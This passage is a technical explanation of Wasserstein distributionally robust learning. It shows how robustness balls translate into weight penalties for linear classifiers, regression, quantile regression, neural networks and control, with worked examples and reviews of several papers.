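In linear prediction, too, the Lipschitz constant of the loss depends on the decision, which here is the vector of weights w. A model learns from N examples, each with a feature vector ξ̂_i and an outcome ŷ_i, and predicts the outcome from the weighted sum ⟨w, ξ⟩. Large weights make the loss sensitive to small changes in the features, so minimising the worst-case expected loss over a ball around the data penalises them.

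### The penalty on the weights

In classification, the outcome is a label, +1 or −1, such as spam or legitimate email, and the model predicts the sign of ⟨w, ξ⟩. The margin y⟨w, ξ⟩ is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss L(y⟨w, ξ⟩) falls as the margin grows. In regression, the outcome is a number and the loss is L(⟨w, ξ⟩ − y). Suppose that L is convex, that features can take any value and that the opponent cannot change outcomes. One unit of distance changes ⟨w, ξ⟩ by at most ‖w‖∗, so the loss has Lipschitz constant Lip(L)‖w‖∗ in the features. The closed form for convex losses then gives

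worst-case expectation = average loss on the data + ε Lip(L) ‖w‖∗.

Kuhn and colleagues list the Lipschitz constants Lip(L) of the usual losses in their 2019 tutorial. The constant is 1 for the logistic loss, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin) of support vector machines, and the absolute error. For the quantile loss at level α, it is the larger of α and 1 − α.

Here is the hinge loss with weights w = (2, −1) and three examples:

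| Features | Label | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average loss is 0.667. Let ε = 0.1 and measure distance in the 1-norm. The third example already has a positive loss, and the opponent can spend the whole budget on moving it by 0.3. He raises its first feature to 1.3, which raises its loss to 2.6 and the average to 0.867. The formula gives the same number, 0.667 + 0.1 · 2. Other norms give other penalties:

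| Distance between feature vectors | Penalty on the weights | Penalty for w = (2, −1) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | Largest absolute weight | 2 | 0.867 |
| Euclidean norm | Euclidean length | 2.24 | 0.890 |
| ∞-norm | Sum of absolute weights | 3 | 0.967 |

The last penalty is the one used in the lasso, a popular method that tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Under the ∞-norm, moving all the features by the same amount covers no more distance than moving one, so every nonzero weight adds to the loss the opponent can cause.

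### What a changed label costs

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, let the opponent change labels too. The distance between two examples is the distance between their features, plus κ if their labels differ. With infinite κ, the model is ordinary logistic regression with the penalty ε‖w‖∗. With finite κ, flipping the label of an example with margin m raises its loss from log(1 + e^(−m)) to log(1 + e^m), an increase of exactly m. Writing m_i for the margin of example i, the robust problem is

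minimise λε + (1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (1/N) Σ max(0, m_i − λκ) over w and λ ≥ ‖w‖∗.

A flip is worthwhile only if m_i exceeds λκ. When λ equals ‖w‖∗, the example must therefore lie further than κ from the decision boundary, because its distance from that boundary is m_i/‖w‖∗.

Suppose there are 100 examples, ‖w‖∗ = 2, κ = 1 and ε = 0.05. Five examples have a margin of 6, and the others have margins below 2. The radius ε allows the opponent to flip five labels, which raises the average loss by 0.05 · 6 = 0.3. Moving features instead would raise it by only 0.1. A finite κ therefore penalises very confident predictions, which incur a large loss if a recorded label is wrong.

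On 1,000 examples, the robust problem took 9.2 seconds to solve, compared with 4.2 for the penalised problem and 2.1 for the plain one. Two linear programs, built on the same idea as those for fixed events, bound a classifier's true error rate from above and below. These took 0.05 seconds. In the cutting-surface experiments described earlier, the robust model did significantly better on real data more often than it did significantly worse.

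Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and co-authors interpret infinite κ as a belief that the features determine the label and that every recorded label is correct, and they consider this untenable in most applications. The first part of the interpretation is too strong, because two examples with opposite labels can move to the same features at a finite transport cost. However, infinite κ does force every distribution in the ball to have the same share of each label as the data. This undermines the simplest guarantee, which relies on the ball containing the true distribution P. If 30% of all emails are spam, a sample of 100 contains exactly 30 spam messages with a probability of about 9%, so the ball contains P at most 9% of the time, however large ε is. A certificate for the plain penalty has to come from the sharper arguments that do not require the ball to contain P.

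In regression, if moving an outcome by one unit has a finite transport cost c, the penalty becomes ε Lip(L) times the larger of ‖w‖∗ and 1/c. When ‖w‖∗ is below 1/c, the penalty stays at ε Lip(L)/c regardless of the weights, because moving the outcomes can raise the loss more per unit of transport cost than moving the inputs.

### Squared loss

Least squares does not work with a type-1 ball. With fixed outcomes and unrestricted features, the worst-case loss is infinite for every w other than 0 at any positive radius, as it was for the loss ξ² earlier. The type-1 robust regression would therefore set w to 0 and use none of the features, however much data the firm had.

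The usual remedy is a type-2 ball. Kuhn and colleagues give the worst case for fixed outcomes as

( √(mean squared error on the data) + ε‖w‖∗ )².

Moving a data point by a distance d_i changes its prediction error by at most ‖w‖∗d_i. By the triangle inequality for root mean squares, the root of the mean squared error grows by at most ‖w‖∗ times the root mean square of the d_i, which the type-2 ball limits to ε. Moving each point in proportion to its current error attains this bound. With a mean squared error of 4, ‖w‖∗ = 3 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case mean squared error is (2 + 0.3)² = 5.29. If distances are measured in the ∞-norm, minimising this worst case is a variant of the lasso.

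A firm can keep the type-1 ball by switching to the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to δ and linear with slope δ beyond. The penalty is then εδ‖w‖∗. The firm can also bound the features, which makes the worst case finite but requires maximising a convex loss over a bounded support, a hard problem.

### Quantile regression

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* examines a Lipschitz loss under Wasserstein balls of type higher than 1. Quantile regression fits a line ⟨w, ξ⟩ + s, where s is the intercept, so that outcomes fall below it with probability α. Both features and outcomes can move, and a single norm measures their joint movement. For a type-1 ball of radius ε, the robust problem adds ε max(α, 1 − α) times the dual norm of (w, −1) to the average loss.

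In quantile regression with types above 1, a penalty with a smaller constant than for type 1 gives the same optimal value and weights as the robust problem. At α = 0.9, the constant is 0.9 for type 1, 0.3 for type 2 and 0.18 for type ∞. However, the robust intercept differs from the penalised one. For type 2 at α = 0.9, it is higher by 1.33ε times the dual norm of (w, −1). Among convex losses, only the quantile loss, up to scaling and shifting, allows such an additive penalty for types above 1 once the intercept is optimised.

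The shift matters in small samples, where ordinary quantile regression tends to underestimate high quantiles. In simulations with 30 features and 50 observations, the correct intercept at α = 0.9 was 6.41. Ordinary quantile regression gave 3.20 on average, the penalised version 4.44 and the type-2 robust version 7.21. The robust version overshot, but at this level the loss per unit is nine times as large for predicting too low as for predicting too high. Its loss on new data was lower than the penalised version's at 50 and 100 observations, and the gap narrowed at 200.

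A type-1 ball does not change the intercept. In a separate simulation with the ∞-norm, type 1 gave the highest loss of all the types tested, and in small samples it did about as badly as a model that ignored the features. The radius followed a fixed N^(−1/2) rule and was not tuned for each type, so part of this gap may reflect the larger penalty constant. A related two-step method first fits the weights by least squares, then estimates a quantile of the residuals robustly over a type-1 ball. The radius has no effect on this estimate, just as it has no effect on the newsvendor's order, which is a quantile of demand.

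The same work proves that a radius of order N^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, gives a valid certificate for all weights and intercepts at once, provided that the data have a finite moment of order slightly above 2. With 30 features and α = 0.9, the formula gives a radius above 18,000/√N, which is more than 180 at N = 10,000. In the numerical test of this guarantee, the largest radius considered was 2, and the smallest valid radius shrank at about N^(−1/2). The rate therefore seems right, but the constant is too large for the formula to be useful in setting a radius.

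### Neural networks

A neural network passes the features through several layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is no longer convex in the features, so the closed form fails and the inner maximisation has many local maxima. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein bound still holds, so the worst case is at most the average loss plus ε times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Computing that constant exactly is NP-hard in general. A common substitute is the product of the layers' operator norms. A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

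*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) approximates robust training of neural networks by adding a convex penalty to the average loss. The network can then be trained by stochastic proximal gradient descent, which alternates gradient steps on random examples with steps that shrink the weights.

The product of the layers' norms can be far above the true Lipschitz constant. Consider a ReLU network with two inputs and six layers. The odd layers multiply the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the even layers do the reverse. The network outputs its two inputs with negative values set to zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but every layer has norm 10 and the product is 10⁶.

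Even the exact Lipschitz constant can overstate the worst-case expected loss. Suppose that all the data are at 0 and that the loss is 0 up to ξ = 5, rises linearly to 1 at ξ = 5.01, and stays at 1. The Lipschitz constant is 100, which gives a bound of 100ε. But probability has to move 5.01 units to raise the loss by 1, so the worst-case expected loss is only about 0.2ε, and the bound is about 500 times too large. Trained classifiers have such steep regions near the boundaries between classes. Training against the bound reduces these slopes even when they have little effect on the worst-case expected loss.

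Adversarial training takes another route. It fits the network to the most damaging change of each input within a distance ε. This is the robust problem for a type-∞ ball with fixed labels, where each data point has its own limit and the worst case splits into

(1/N) Σ over i of sup over ‖ξ − ξ̂_i‖ ≤ ε of the loss at (ξ, ŷ_i).

Adversarial training has no budget shared across examples, and therefore no λ. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the opponent lowers every margin by ε‖w‖∗. In the example with three emails and the 1-norm, the losses become 0, 0.2 and 2.2, with an average of 0.8, compared with 0.867 for the type-1 ball. The first email has a margin of 2, so changing it by 0.1 does not cause a loss. If every example had such a large margin, adversarial training would add no penalty, but the type-1 penalty would still be ε‖w‖∗, because the opponent could move a vanishing share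 of the probability very far away.

The type-∞ ball suits an attacker who can alter every image slightly, while the type-1 ball suits a few entirely wrong or unusual inputs. The type-∞ ball of radius ε lies inside the type-1 ball of the same radius, so any loss that an adversarial search finds in the type-∞ ball is a lower bound on the type-1 worst case. The Lipschitz bound is an upper bound on the same worst case. For neural networks, the gap between the two may be the only measure of how loose the Lipschitz bound is.

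### Control and repeated decisions

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action influences the next state of the system. Its value function gives the highest expected total reward from each state, with rewards discounted by a factor γ per period. If the value function has Lipschitz constant L and the next-state distribution is only known to lie in a type-1 ball of radius ε, the expected future value is at most Lε lower than under the distribution at the ball's centre. Three papers from 2026 use Lipschitz constants in such settings, but they differ widely in how well they justify doing so.

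In *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026) learn the step sizes of algorithms such as gradient descent from a collection of past problems. They describe each run by the function values along the way and the inner products between gradients and the initial error. The loss is linear in these coordinates, so its Lipschitz constant is known exactly. If the loss is the gap between the final and the optimal function value, it is one of the coordinates and the constant is 1.

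With high probability, the expected loss of the learned step sizes on new problems is then at most the lowest average loss on the past problems plus ε times this constant. It is also no higher than the best guarantee that holds for every problem in the class. But for an algorithm with ten steps, the description of a run has 89 coordinates, and the radius in the theorem shrinks like N^(−1/89), so halving it would take 2⁸⁹ times as many past problems. Ranjan and colleagues choose the radius by cross-validation, so the guarantee does not cover the step sizes they test.

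In experiments on logistic regression problems like those in training, step sizes learned by minimising the average loss solved the most problems. After a change in the scale of the features, they solved almost none to high accuracy, and taking more steps made the results worse. The robust step sizes, trained using the Wasserstein ball, solved every shifted problem to a relative tolerance of 10⁻³, and solved more than the worst-case design did at 10⁻⁴. The computation needed for training limits the method, because each update requires solving a conic program that grows with the number of steps.

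Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch*, assume the Lipschitz property. Their controller assigns 1,000 electric taxis to trips, new locations and chargers in a simulation built from New York taxi records. A neural network proposes actions, and a mixed-integer program adjusts them to meet the limits on batteries, charging ports and grid power. The ball surrounds the observed patterns of demand and travel times, and under its distance, changes that follow the city's layout are smaller than scattered ones.

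The bound Lε only motivates the design. The training procedure fixes a penalty λ and searches for the most harmful scenario by gradient descent. The result is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the worst-case value only if this search is exact. The Lipschitz assumption is also doubtful, since trips last a whole number of five-minute periods and their discounted value jumps when a trip crosses from one period to the next.

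| Version | Net profit in the test week |
|---|---|
| Full method | $1.22 million |
| No robustness | $1.18 million |
| Robust, with an ordinary distance | $1.14 million |
| No feasibility program | $0.66 million |

The best competing method earned $0.70 million, but little of the advantage over it comes from robustness. Robustness added about 3% to profit and 21% to training time, and with an ordinary distance the robust version earned less than the non-robust version. The test week immediately followed the training period, so the experiment was poorly suited to measuring any benefit from robustness.

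*Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) shows by example that the value function can fail to be Lipschitz even when the rewards and dynamics are. The state u lies between 0 and 1, the next state is min(2u, 1), and there is only one action. The discount factor is γ = 1/√2, and the reward is 0 up to u = ½ and √u − 1/√2 above it. The value function is then √u, whose slope is infinite at 0. The gap between two nearby states doubles each period while discounting shrinks its effect by only 29%, so small differences grow.

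No single L then bounds the ratio of the loss in expected value to the radius. If the predicted next state is 0.01, its value is 0.1. An opponent with a radius of 0.001 can move a tenth of the probability to state 0 and cut the expected value to 0.09, a loss of ten times the radius. If the predicted next state is 0.0001 and the radius is 0.00001, the same move causes a loss of a hundred times the radius. Any calculation that relies on a finite L, such as replacing the states by a grid, loses its error bound near 0.

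Wang and Blanchet prove that robustness removes this problem. The robust value function is locally Lipschitz for every positive radius, provided that rewards are nonnegative, rewards and dynamics are Lipschitz, and expected rewards do not grow too quickly. For type 1, the argument uses the fact that the worst-case expected reward is convex and decreasing in the radius ε. If it lies between 0 and H, its slope at ε is at most H/ε in size. When a small change of state moves the next-state distribution by a distance ρ, the ball of radius ε around one distribution lies inside the ball of radius ε + ρ around the other. The worst-case value therefore changes by at most Hρ/ε, plus the direct change in the reward.

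The resulting Lipschitz constant L grows like 1/ε, so the penalty Lε is of order H however small the radius ε, which makes it useless as a certificate. The result is still useful for computation, where it bounds the error from approximating the states by a grid. A Kullback-Leibler ball does not have this effect in the example, because the next state is certain and the ball contains no other distribution.

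### Is it only regularisation under another name?

For a linear model with a Lipschitz loss and fixed outcomes, the robust problem and the penalised problem are the same optimisation problem. Tuning the radius ε by cross-validation therefore gives the same predictor as tuning the weight of an ordinary penalty. The link between robustness and penalties is older than Wasserstein balls. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2017) recount that El Ghaoui and Lebret had already matched robust least squares with a standard penalty, and that Xu and co-authors had done the same for the lasso and support vector machines.

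The robust view helps to choose the penalty. Suppose a firm measures one feature ten times less precisely than the others. It can define the distance so that changes to that feature count for a tenth as much, which under the 1-norm makes the penalty on the feature's weight ten times larger. The taxi experiment suggests that the choice of distance can determine whether robustness helps, though it is a single experiment.

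The guarantees add less than they seem to, because with fixed labels the ball usually does not contain the true distribution, and the bounds of order N^(−1/2) for linear models resemble those that statistical learning theory already gives for linear models with a penalty. The 2017 paper derives one bound without measuring the complexity of the model class, but this bound converges slowly when there are many features, and the version that converges faster requires a limit on the size of the weights.

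The Wasserstein method is more than regularisation under a new name when the robust and regularised problems differ. A finite label cost penalises overconfidence, which a norm on the weights does not do. In quantile regression, the type-2 ball adjusts the intercept and the weights with a single parameter, whereas starting from the penalty would require tuning a separate correction. The ball also improves on older robust formulations, in which the opponent moves each training example intact within a joint budget. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree if the data meet a condition on their spread or, in classification, on separability. Without that condition, no efficient algorithm is known for the older version, but the Wasserstein version remains easy to solve. For neural networks, the method differs from regularisation because the penalty is only a bound on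 the robust problem, and the two can have quite different solutions.
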